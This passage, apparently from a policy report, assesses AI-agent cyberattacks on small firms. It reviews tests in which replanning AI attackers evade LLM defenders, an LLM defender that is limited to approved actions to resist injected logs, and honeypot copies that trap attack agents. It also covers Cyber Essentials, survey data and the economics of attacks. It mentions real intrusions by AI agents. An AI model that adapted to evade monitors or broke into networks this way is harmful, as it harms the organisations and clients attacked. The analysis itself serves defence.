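| Claude Code, a general-purpose agent | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, with a person running its commands | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora, which plans the whole attack in advance | 84% | 20% | 0% |

All four systems used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the differences in their results come mainly from how they organise the attack. Aurora did well when there was almost no monitoring but failed completely against the strong defender, because it couldn't change its plan after being caught. ZERO-APT, which replans after each setback, still succeeded about half the time. A defender that stops today's scripted attacks may therefore do much worse against an agent that uses each detection to revise its plan.

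The defenders were also language models, which read activity logs after each of the attacker's moves. The weak defender had logs full of ordinary activity and no detection rules. The medium one had four rules and logs without the ordinary activity. The strong one also had information about which methods this attacker tended to use. The weak defender correctly detected ZERO-APT 3.3% of the time, the medium one 31.4%, and the strong one 49.1%, so even the strong defender missed it about half the time.

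However, the defender only detects attacks. If a third AI system, the judge, accepts the defender's evidence, the attacker loses whatever it gained in that round and may not use the blocked method again, but it keeps its access to the network and tries something else. The attacker gets 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the task. A real security team might disconnect the machine after the first detection and end the attack there, in which case 52% would be far too high. The judge also gives the attacker help that real intruders don't get, by explaining how the defender caught it or what the defender overlooked.

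The test favours the defender in other ways too. A working company can't remove ordinary activity from its logs, and its security team seldom knows in advance who will attack. Moving from the weak to the medium defender changes both the logs and the rules, so we can't tell how much the rules achieved alone. Zheng and Zhu's percentages therefore don't measure the risk to a real network, which would also be much larger than their two servers. All four attackers did worse each time the defender got stronger, and that pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

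### Acting on an alert

Attackers can move on within minutes, so an AI defender that responds by itself is attractive, but a mistaken response can do damage of its own. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limits this risk by letting the model investigate but not act. The model has to file a report in a fixed format, and separate software carries out the requested action only if it is on an approved list. An attacker who misled the model through something planted in the logs could still trigger only an action from that list.

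They tested the arrangement in 18 trials. In 13, the defender blocked the connection to the attacker's server between 26 and 76 seconds after it received the case. The attack stopped at the first machine, and nothing was stolen. In the other five, the attack ran to the end, infecting seven machines and taking four files. In one of those failures, the model wrongly concluded that there was no confirmed attack. In the other four, the model didn't deliver a final report in the required format, so the software ignored its findings. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, and the much older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in two of six.

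The attacker in these trials was apparently not an AI. The test system ran a scenario modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware operation that hit the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and the attacker always used the same server. The trials are evidence of how fast an AI defender can respond to a familiar kind of attack, but they don't test how it would cope with an AI agent that looks for another route.

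Barbieri and colleagues also ran no trials without an attack, so their results don't show how often their defender would block harmless activity. A large transfer to an outside server could be theft or a nightly backup, and the surveyors would soon switch off a defender that blocked their backups every week.

Boboila and colleagues had the same problem when they gave models raw security logs. The best model they tried read the logs 3.7 times too slowly to keep up, only 3.8% of its findings were correct, and running it for a year would have cost about $37 million. Their defender therefore condenses the logs first. Fixed rules then handle the clear cases immediately, and a language model handles the rest, using a memory of what the defender has already tried. In one attack whose traces were too ambiguous for the rules, the rules alone lost all five of the attacker's targets, but adding the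 model protected all five.

Their attacker works through a list of alternatives when something fails, but doesn't adapt to the defender's behaviour. If Zheng and Zhu's results are a guide, this makes the attacker easier to stop. Boboila and colleagues also describe a limit on automated defence that better models may not remove. The password of a domain's main administrator account is often stored in dozens of services and scheduled jobs, and nobody has a complete list. Changing it during an attack could break those services, so an automated defender can restrict the account but has to leave the password change to a person.

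### Sending the attacker to a copy

A defender can also let the attack continue somewhere harmless. A honeypot is a fake system or file that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Roh, Ryu and colleagues combined honeypots with a complete copy of the system under attack.

Before the attack, a language model reads the source code of a web application, predicts where an attacker might strike, and adds decoys such as fake pages and fake passwords. This took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 for a typical application. During the attack, ordinary software monitors each visitor. Once a visitor uses a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, all its further requests go to an isolated copy of the application that contains only fake secrets.

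Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. The researchers had developed the decoys against this model and these applications, so they repeated the test with ARTEX, an open-source attack system that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX broke into 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none.

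ARTEX's exploits mostly kept working, but against the copy instead of the real system. They succeeded there in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. This matters for zero-days because the defender can protect an application without knowing which flaw the attacker will use. The model that planned the decoys had identified the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 applications. In the others, the attacker usually revealed itself by trying other things first. The software typically recognised an ARTEX run as an attack after six requests, or 27 seconds.

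The defence therefore depends on the attacker making noise, as Opus 4.6's detection did on the healthcare and government network. An attacker that already knew where the flaw was might need only one request, which could reach the real application. The test also made it easy to link a series of requests to one visitor, which is harder on the internet.

Across 110 valid runs with decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. Five of those reports also correctly identified something else as a decoy. A criminal who trusted such a report might stop too early or try to sell worthless data.

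Roh and colleagues ran each task once per condition. They didn't compare their method with simply blocking a recognised attacker, so we can't say whether the copy protects an application better, although it does keep the attacker busy. An automated visitor that only followed links was never mistaken for an attacker in 117 runs, but unlike real customers, it didn't log in, search or upload anything. Each task involved one web application attacked from outside, so the results cover initial access and not whether decoys would work against an agent already moving through an office network.

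### Human security teams

The defenders in these tests are all software rather than human security teams, and most start with complete documentation and permission to change anything. Evidence about human defenders comes from real networks. At Hugging Face, people and software together caught a group of AI agents, but only after the agents had spread through several clusters over a weekend. In CISA's exercises, the attackers and defenders were both human, and defenders who knew about the intrusion still needed weeks to push the red team back.

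A human team would probably avoid some of the AI defenders' mistakes. It would know that customers need the web servers, and it would be unlikely to lock itself out of its own network. But it would respond more slowly and would often need someone else's permission or help. If the surveyors hired a monitoring company, its staff might spot an intruder within minutes on a Saturday night. They would then ring the firm, which would ring the contractor, who may be the only person who knows how to disconnect the file server.

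## The security baseline, and how many organisations meet it

If the surveyors wanted to improve their network, they might first ask how much security a firm of 20 people should have. People usually call this a baseline, but they use the word in three senses: what an official scheme requires, what organisations actually do, and what would be enough against the attackers a firm is likely to face. The third is harder to establish than the other two, because it changes as attackers improve and people disagree about it.

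Cyber Essentials, the scheme AISI recommends, dates from 2014. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) run it, and the company IASME delivers it. An organisation answers a questionnaire, has its board sign off the answers, and receives a one-year certificate if it passes. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent test of the organisation's systems. Some government contracts require certification. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes the scheme as protecting against the most common attacks from the internet but not addressing advanced, targeted ones.

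### What Cyber Essentials requires

The current requirements took effect on 27 April 2026. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) had announced the changes in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so they were not a response to it. According to Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics*, applicants must now use multi-factor authentication on cloud services to pass, and can fail automatically over late patches for serious flaws. The five controls, which NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out in detail, stayed the same. Most of them address weaknesses that attackers used in the cases and tests described earlier.

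| Control | Main requirements | A weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block uninvited connections, and keep administration pages off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection | The exposed management pages in the FortiGate campaign |
| Secure configuration | Remove unneeded accounts and software, and change default passwords | The default passwords that an AI defender left on its monitoring software |
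| Security update management | Use supported software, and fix serious flaws within 14 days | The known, unfixed flaw in OpenAI's research systems |
| User access control | Limit access to what each job needs, and use multi-factor authentication where available | The bookkeeper's stolen password |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved programs | The ransomware in Barbieri and colleagues' trials |

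A surveyors' office that met these requirements would have been much harder to attack. An attacker couldn't have got through the gateway with the bookkeeper's password alone, and her account couldn't have opened folders she didn't need. The requirement for unique credentials arguably also rules out using one administrator password for 20 laptops, though the NCSC doesn't mention that case.

Meeting the requirements would not necessarily have prevented other attacks. The attackers at the US federal agency got into its first server 11 days after the flaw became public. Even if the fix came out the same day as the disclosure, an organisation could have met the 14-day deadline and still had that server breached. The NCSC considers 14 days a compromise, because a longer period would be a serious risk and a shorter one may be impractical.

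The scheme also leaves out the custom parts of web applications, for which the NCSC recommends good development and testing instead. The flaws that let agents into Hugging Face were in software that processes its users' files, and the application that Anthropic's research model broke into may also have been custom-built. Certification would probably not have revealed either problem.

### Nobody has to be watching

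Cyber Essentials covers four of the seven parts of security posture: exposure, patching, configuration and credentials. It doesn't require organisations to segment their networks, although they can use a separate segment to isolate outdated software or to leave some systems out of the certificate. It also doesn't require them to keep logs, look for intruders or plan a response, and it recommends backups without requiring them.

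The closest thing to a response is a process for changing passwords promptly when someone knows or suspects that an attacker has them. At the surveyors' office, where nobody reads the logs, staff would seldom change them in time. AISI includes comprehensive logging among the basics it recommends, so a firm that only gets certified has not followed all of AISI's advice.

A certified organisation can therefore be fairly well hardened without being defended. An agent that gets in through a zero-day or a careless employee will find fewer weaknesses, but it can keep trying for as long as its token budget lasts. For example, an organisation can meet the limit on password guessing by making users wait longer after each wrong guess and allowing no more than 10 guesses in five minutes. That still permits up to 2,880 guesses a day on one account, or about 40,000 over the 14 days that a typical intruder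 goes unnoticed. This is far too few to find a long random password, but enough to get through a list of common ones. Someone who read the logs would see the attempts on the first day.

It is practical to leave monitoring out because many small firms would probably not apply if the scheme required it. The contractor can change a setting once and check it every year, but somebody has to monitor a network every day.

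### What organisations actually do

Researchers questioned 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The surveyors' office would count as a small business.

| Share of businesses that... | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report holding Cyber Essentials | – | 12% | – | 35% | 5% |
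| report controls in all five of its areas | – | – | 51% | 70% | 24% |
| require two-factor authentication for at least some access | 43% | – | 79% | 90% | 47% |
| have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | – | – | 56% | 73% | 34% |
| use security monitoring tools or monitor users' activity | – | – | 80% | 91% | 48% |
| have a formal incident response plan | 21% | – | 57% | 76% | 25% |

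Most British businesses are micro businesses, so the overall figures are close to those for the smallest firms. Three quarters of businesses don't report having basic controls in all five areas, and about half do neither kind of monitoring. Large firms do far better, but their percentages are rough because only 155 took part.

Firms can also report measures they have only partly carried out. A firm that requires a second proof of identity for email but not for its gateway can still count towards the 47%. Another may own a monitoring tool that nobody checks. The patching figure could be too high or too low, because some firms don't follow their policies, while others have no policy but let their laptops update automatically.

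Even the number of certified organisations is uncertain. The survey's estimates imply about 1.4 million businesses, and 5% of those would be about 70,000. But IASME's records, quoted in DSIT's evaluation, show only 31,294 certified organisations of all kinds in the year to February 2024. Growth since then may explain part of the difference, but some respondents probably think their firm is certified when it isn't. Another 18% didn't know whether their organisation followed Cyber Essentials or either of two related standards, although the survey asks for the person most responsible for security. The Record, a security news site, says under 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified in early 2024, but that total presumably includes people who work alone.

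The share of businesses using two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47% in a year, and reported certification among small businesses rose from 5% to 12%. However, the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share of all businesses with controls in all five areas is still below its 2020/2021 level of 29%. The interviews ended months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the survey can't show whether the announcement changed anyone's behaviour.

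### Whether the measures reduce harm

The most impressive evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. DSIT's evaluation quotes an NCSC estimate, based on claims in 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. A 2026 government press release gives 92% again, as the previous year's result. The gap may have stayed the same, or the government may have reused the old figure, so it's safer not to count the two as separate results.

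The larger problem is selection, because a firm that applies for a certificate probably cares more about security than one that doesn't, and might have made fewer claims anyway. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate itself changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will make 77% fewer claims. With these invented numbers, the gap would reach only 88% even if every certified firm were careful. Selection would therefore have to be very strong to explain a 92% gap by itself, so the certificate probably accounts for at least part of it.

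DSIT's evaluation gives good reason to suspect a selection effect. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate, and 76% had taken further security measures. Those measures could partly explain why certified organisations make fewer claims, though the scheme may have encouraged organisations to take them.

Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same medium and large organisations over several years, found that those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve on the five controls afterwards. A comparison at a single point in time could therefore show many recent victims among the organisations with good controls, because the attack prompted them to improve.

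Firms that were required to certify provide a better test. The NCSC cites a wealth manager that required Cyber Essentials Plus from more than 2,800 partner firms and reported about 80% fewer incidents. Both careful and careless partners had to take part, which removes much of the selection problem. However, this is a before-and-after comparison at a single company, and other things may have changed during the same period. Government contracts could allow a similar test, since 35% of certified organisations in DSIT's evaluation gave them as their main reason for first applying. A study could compare those organisations' claims with those of similar firms that don't sell to the government.

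The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-originating vulnerabilities it examined. This does not mean that the controls would stop 99% of attacks, because an attacker may need only one remaining vulnerability. Most of the evaluation's other evidence is opinion. For example, 82% of certified organisations were confident that the controls protect them, but uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which DSIT attributes to likely overconfidence.

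All of this evidence concerns attacks by people, and nearly all of it predates capable agents. It supports the claim that basic measures prevent many ordinary attacks. According to the FortiGate attacker's notes, patched systems and closed connections made that attacker give up, which suggests that the measures also work against some attackers who use AI. No comparable evidence exists yet from certified firms attacked by autonomous agents.

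### The security poverty line

In the early 2010s the security analyst Wendy Nather coined the phrase "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation can't protect itself effectively. An organisation below the line may lack money, people who know what to do, or the influence to make a supplier fix a product.

DSIT's survey shows the shortage of people. In micro businesses, security was most often the responsibility of the chief executive, another senior manager or the owner, and only 3% had someone in an IT role. In small businesses, it most often fell to a general office manager. One micro business owner asked his grandchildren for advice but found they went "too deep". Only 13% of micro and small businesses had heard of the NCSC's guide written for them. Among businesses of all sizes that had seen government guidance, 46% did nothing in response.

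Money is a less obvious obstacle. Most breaches that firms notice cost them very little, so a firm judging by its own experience may reasonably decide to spend its money elsewhere. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and for micro and small businesses the 95th percentile was £4,000. A contract for round-the-clock monitoring could easily cost more than that every year.

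But that experience is a poor guide to the worst cases. DSIT warns that its survey doesn't fully capture rare, very expensive incidents. The average cost of a significant incident is £195,000, according to the 2026 press release. Firms also can't report intrusions they never noticed. Breaches were reported by 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large ones. Micro businesses may attract fewer attacks, but they also have fewer ways to detect them.

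Old systems are another obstacle. A large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines depended on old software that wouldn't meet Cyber Essentials. The NCSC allows an organisation to keep unsupported software in a separate part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet. The manufacturer could presumably do this if its machines can work offline, but it would have to redesign the network without stopping production.

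Many small firms also depend on suppliers they can't easily check. In the survey, 64% of small businesses had an external security provider, but only 22% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The chief executive of one small business said its IT provider had the final say. A medium-sized business said its managers had bought a new customer database even though it didn't support multi-factor authentication. If that database is a cloud service, the business can't pass Cyber Essentials until the supplier adds the feature or the business switches to another product.

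Outside help can bring a firm up to the baseline. Since 2023, the NCSC's Cyber Advisor scheme has offered small organisations practical help from approved advisers. The surveyors' contractor could also do much of the work, because Cyber Essentials mostly requires settings he already knows how to change. An afternoon a month may be enough to maintain those settings, but he would need more time to correct them initially.

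### Using the same models in defence

AI models could make some of this expertise cheaper. Two British trials used current models to look for weaknesses before an attacker could find them.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test that AISI staff ran on a separate copy of their own research platform, which held no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. They used three methods. A model read the source code and reported possible flaws, an agent tried on its own to break through the platform's restrictions, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action.

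The autonomous agent and the guided model both found a serious flaw in how the platform separated its users. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could exploit it to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack using less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

Having the models read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most staff time. The models labelled many problems "high" or "critical" that were less serious. Some were deliberate choices, and other parts of the system already made up for some of the rest. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to tell which reports mattered.

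The trial also gave AISI rare evidence of how ordinary monitoring responds to an agent, because the copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system recognised some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI didn't test whether anyone would have responded in time. Even among the 48% of businesses that do some monitoring, a firm with only the basic kind of system might have seen nothing.

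The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a second, larger trial, in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month using models to examine publicly available government code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including flaws that let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

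The best results came from dividing the work into narrow steps. One team had a series of agents check and challenge each other's findings before a person verified those that remained. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model. It also found that models report possible flaws much faster than people can check them, and that flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

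### Whether a small firm could act on the findings

Many small firms could afford the token costs in both trials, but those costs don't include the time of the experts who checked and fixed what the models found. The government's 407 findings come to about 45 for each organisation. If the surveyors received 45 findings and each finding took an hour to check, a contractor who comes for one four-hour afternoon a month would need about 11 months to check them all, before fixing anything. Meanwhile, the firm would have a detailed list of its own weaknesses, which would be useful to an intruder who found it in a shared folder.

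The surveyors' list would probably be shorter and simpler. They don't write software, so they have no source code to review, and their main weaknesses are shared passwords, late updates and a folder that everyone can open. A model could probably find these and explain them in plain language, and the contractor could fix most of them without specialist knowledge. But he would still have to notice when the model was wrong. For example, he might disable an account on its advice and not realise that the invoicing system depended on it until invoices stopped going out.

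IT providers may be better suited than their clients to finding and fixing vulnerabilities. One department in the government trial turned a review of hundreds of services into reusable instructions that other teams could apply in the same way. A provider that looks after 50 similar offices could likewise check a type of finding once and apply the fix everywhere. A medium-sized construction firm told DSIT's interviewers that its provider had recently started to search for vulnerabilities and fix them. But a provider needs administrator access to every client's network to do this, and the FortiGate attacker seems to have reached several providers of this kind.

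## Does cheap autonomous attack raise the baseline?

The contractor could close most of the surveyors' gaps in a few extra afternoons, but the partners might ask why they should pay for those afternoons now. The office has had the same weaknesses for years and nothing has happened. The case for acting now has five steps:

1. AI agents can take over weakly defended networks.
2. Many ordinary organisations have such networks.
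3. Attackers will have such agents.
4. Cheaper attacks make more organisations worth attacking.
5. So security that used to be enough no longer is.

The economics in the fourth step matters most. Weak networks and capable criminals existed before 2026, yet most small firms got through a given year without a serious attack. An agent that does what criminals could already do changes the surveyors' position only if it makes an attack on them more likely.

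### Agents, weak networks and access to the models

AISI's ranges are easier targets than real networks, so its results don't show how often an agent would succeed at an office like the surveyors'. But a criminal who fails nine times out of ten still makes money if the tenth victim pays more than the ten attempts cost. Zero Energy, which had no planted route, and the real intrusions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models make it hard to argue that agents succeed only on networks built for them.

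DSIT's survey, the main evidence that many organisations are weak, counts missing policies and tools, not routes open to an attacker. Many of the firms in it may also have little for an agent to take over. A four-person business that works entirely in a browser has no domain controller and perhaps no file server, so AISI's finding barely applies to it. Still, the survey represents about 1.4 million businesses, and if only one in ten had a network like the surveyors', that would be about 140,000 networks. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government writes that "most successful cyber attacks exploit simple weaknesses". This is only indirect evidence that many organisations are weak, because it describes firms that attackers got into, not how common the weaknesses are among other firms.

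In April it was less clear that attackers would have such agents, since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. By May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a comparable model was generally available. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, even though the model was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

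This counts against the most alarming predictions, but less against the five-step argument, which predicts more break-ins at small firms, few of which would make the news. The public version of GPT-5.5 may also have refused many criminals' requests. Open-weight models remove that obstacle after some months, and attackers have begun to use them. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian cyber actors adapt and retrain open models instead of developing their own.

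*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI to automate parts of a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. The attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers in under two months. Neither example shows criminals using a fully autonomous agent, but people who already use AI for this much of their work will presumably use agents once doing so saves them effort.

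### Why most insecure people escape

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, concludes that most people's accounts and computers escape harm because nobody targets them. There are far too few attackers to target everyone. The internet had two billion users at the time, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each to deal with. The textbook model of security instead assumes that one attacker faces one defender and tries every method until something works, so a defender who leaves a single gap will lose. If this were true of everyone, almost anybody who reused a password would get robbed.

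A criminal who wants money has to choose a victim, get in, and turn the access into money. Each step costs something, and the average gain over all attempts, including failed ones, has to exceed the cost. An attack can therefore work on many people and still lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses dogs' names as an example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

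Herley also calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, as when a criminal sends a phishing email to two million people instead of one million. An attack that takes separate work on each victim isn't scalable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that because wealth is so concentrated, an attacker who puts effort into each victim does best to ignore nearly everyone.

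The attack on the surveyors' office combines both kinds of work. A criminal can scan the internet for gateways at almost no extra cost per firm, but searching one firm's folders and laptops has always taken a person's time. An agent makes each search much cheaper, but not scalable in Herley's sense, because each additional network requires more tokens.

Attackers also waste effort on the wrong victims, because they can't see from outside who would be profitable. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one success in 20 attacks to break even. Herley calculates that the attacker then needs a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the profitable targets than among the others. If each attack cost a tenth as much, one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would need to be only 50 times more common. So an attacker with cheap agents can choose victims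 less carefully and still profit.

The attacker then has to get paid. Banks can reverse most transfers from a hacked account, so thieves need people who will pass the money on before that happens. Infected computers sold for $100 to $180 per thousand in the market data Herley cites. Those prices are old, and his analysis mostly concerns individual internet users. Companies are more attractive victims because they usually have more money, anyone can look up their size, and with ransomware the victim pays, so the attacker doesn't need a buyer. Being unprofitable to attack has therefore probably protected companies less than individuals, but it may still explain much of the surveyors' luck.

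### What an attack has to earn

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* what the attacker earns from a success, and *c* the cost of an attempt. An attack is profitable on average when *p* × *V* exceeds *c*, so a target isn't worth attacking if *V* is below the break-even value of *c* / *p*.

The figures in the next table are illustrative. They assume that a skilled person's work on one network costs $2,000, based on AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones and a rate of $100 an hour. An agent does the same work for $85 in tokens. In the last three rows, getting access and extorting the victim add $1,000 to each attempt.

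| Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (skilled work only) | 30% | about $6,700 |
| $85 (tokens only) | 30% | about $280 |
| $3,000 (skilled work, access and extortion) | 30% | $10,000 |
| $1,085 (tokens, access and extortion) | 30% | about $3,600 |
| $1,085 (tokens, access and extortion) | 1% | about $108,500 |

The $85 token cost is for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which never finished the range, but the 30% success rate is for the first Mythos Preview. IAPS puts Mythos Preview's running costs at roughly five times those of Opus 4.6. Raising the token cost to $425 only moves the break-even value from $3,600 to $4,750. Uncertainty about the success rate matters more. AISI's ten attempts are compatible with a rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, which at $1,085 per attempt gives a break-even value anywhere from $15,500 down to about $1,700.

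Suppose the surveyors have a 20% chance of paying a $25,000 ransom. An attacker who broke in would then earn $5,000 on average. The firm isn't worth attacking at $3,000 per attempt, but it is at $1,085, even though its office hasn't changed. The five-step argument is most convincing for firms like this, which are too small to interest a skilled criminal but defended weakly enough for an agent to break in.

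Further cuts in token prices would make little difference. Even if tokens were free, the break-even value would be about $3,300, because the attacker would still have to pay for access and extortion. Criminals would gain more from agents that got in by themselves or negotiated with victims.

Hardening can make up for the lower cost of an attack. The surveyors could bring the break-even value back to $10,000 by cutting the agent's chance of success from 30% to about 11%. At 1%, attacking them wouldn't be profitable for anyone who expected to get less than $108,500 from them. That figure is too high because it includes extortion work in every attempt, though an attacker does that work only after a success. If half of the $1,000 is for extortion, the break-even value is $59,000, still far above what the surveyors would pay.

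Backups reduce what the attacker can earn. If the surveyors could restore their own files, the chance of them paying might fall from 20% to 5%. They would then be worth $1,250 to an attacker and would no longer be a profitable target. An attacker could still threaten to publish the client database, so backups might help less than this.

The table also uses the same success rate for a person and an agent, which favors the agent. An expert who succeeded 90% of the time at $3,000 per attempt would break even at about $3,300. That is slightly less than the agent's break-even point, so on those numbers the agent doesn't make any new target profitable.

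Autonomous AI could still lead to many more attacks. A person who spends 20 hours on each network can attack about a hundred in a working year and will choose the ones that pay best, so a firm that would yield only $5,000 is fairly safe while more profitable targets remain. Anyone with $8,500 can buy tokens for a hundred attempts. IAPS expects the shortage of human operators to limit attacks less as AI takes over more of the work. But human time will limit the number of attacks as long as people have to arrange access and negotiate ransoms.

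### Whether more targets mean a higher baseline

If many more small firms become worth attacking, what most organisations do could become inadequate even though the official requirements remain good enough. The surveyors never had adequate security. They were just unprofitable to attack, and cheap agents may change that. A similar firm that meets Cyber Essentials relies on its controls instead. If those controls keep an agent's chance of success near 1%, cheaper tokens hardly affect the firm.

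However, an attack's 1% chance of success against the certified firm may rise, because agents are improving and can find zero-days, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to watch for intruders. At 5%, the break-even value would fall from $108,500 to $21,700, even if nothing changed at the firm. Without measurements from certified firms, the chance of success is the least certain part of the argument.

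A higher baseline also costs money. Herley (2009) argues that most security advice burdens users more than it benefits them, because everyone has to follow it every day and only a few would ever have become victims. For example, if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses to avoid phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

The surveyors can use the same reasoning to decide which measures to buy. Suppose cheap agents double their yearly chance of a significant incident from 1% to 2%. At the government's average of £195,000 per incident, their expected loss rises from £1,950 to £3,900 a year. A monitoring contract for £10,000 a year would cost more than it could save. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the government now offers certification to smaller firms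 for £80 to £125 plus tax. Certification would be worth that fee even if it prevented only one incident in 20, though the firm would also have to pay for the contractor's time.

An average incident at a firm of 20 people probably costs less than £195,000, which makes monitoring even worse value. But this calculation leaves out the harm a theft would do to the clients whose data the firm holds, and they have no say in what the surveyors spend.

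### The same basics, more urgently

People who accept most of the argument disagree about what organisations should do, and some emphasise security fundamentals. AISI takes its April result as a sign of "the importance of cybersecurity basics". After the FortiGate campaign, AWS wrote that "strong defensive fundamentals remain the most effective countermeasure". NCSC's *Why 'building strong foundations' has never mattered more* (2026) calls the fundamentals "still the best way to repel many of the commodity attacks we see today", meaning attacks that use common methods against whoever is vulnerable. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) gives similar advice.

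Richard Horne, who runs the British NCSC, expects many more incidents because attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The incidents so far support him. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

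The NCSC's evidence is already dated, though. Its review covers September 2025 to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). More than half of that period came before Mythos Preview, and all of it came before GPT-6 Astra.

These statements also don't imply that the basics are enough. The most effective countermeasure available may still fail often, and "many" commodity attacks doesn't mean all of them. Horne describes Cyber Essentials as a starting point and wants organisations to build on it according to their size, complexity and risk. But a firm of 20 people may find it hard to tell how much more it should do.

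### A higher and faster standard

IAPS argues that defenders who rely only on fixing flaws after they are found "cannot keep pace with accelerating discovery". It reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. If attackers typically need 20 hours, the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for fixing serious flaws is far too long.

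The 20-hour average may exaggerate the change. It covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority of all flaws. If the tracker behind these figures sorts flaws by disclosure date, the latest number is also biased downwards. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 could appear in that month's data only if attackers had used it almost immediately, while a flaw from 2018 would be counted even if attackers took years to exploit it. Attackers are probably getting faster, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

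Official advice has begun to move beyond the basics. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, by the IT company ramsac, lists five priorities for organisations from the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The priorities are to expose fewer systems, patch faster, retire old systems, strengthen control over identities and access, and rehearse the response to an incident, a step Cyber Essentials doesn't require.

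Some organisations can't patch much faster, however strict the standard. IAPS cites a 2024 survey on industrial equipment in which only 15% of organisations installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half said they lacked people or expertise, and about as many worried about having to stop operations. A two-day deadline would mostly lead such organisations to miss deadlines more often. Separating old equipment from the rest of the network would probably help them more.

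The technology writer Drew Breunig has suggested a far more demanding standard. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that to harden a system, defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". This may be roughly right for a popular browser or database, because one discovery can be used against thousands of victims. The surveyors don't need to outspend the attacker, only to make an attack unprofitable, because a criminal who wants a profit has no reason to spend more on their office than it is likely to return.

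### Little change

Others think the danger is overstated. Epoch AI describes sceptics who believe Anthropic exaggerated, or at least that "people should chill out about Mythos". The law firm Stephenson Harwood takes the milder view that an asymmetry "already exists, and AI appears to sharpen it". On this view, ordinary criminals could already break into the surveyors' office through a shared password, so the surveyors need the same security they needed five years ago.

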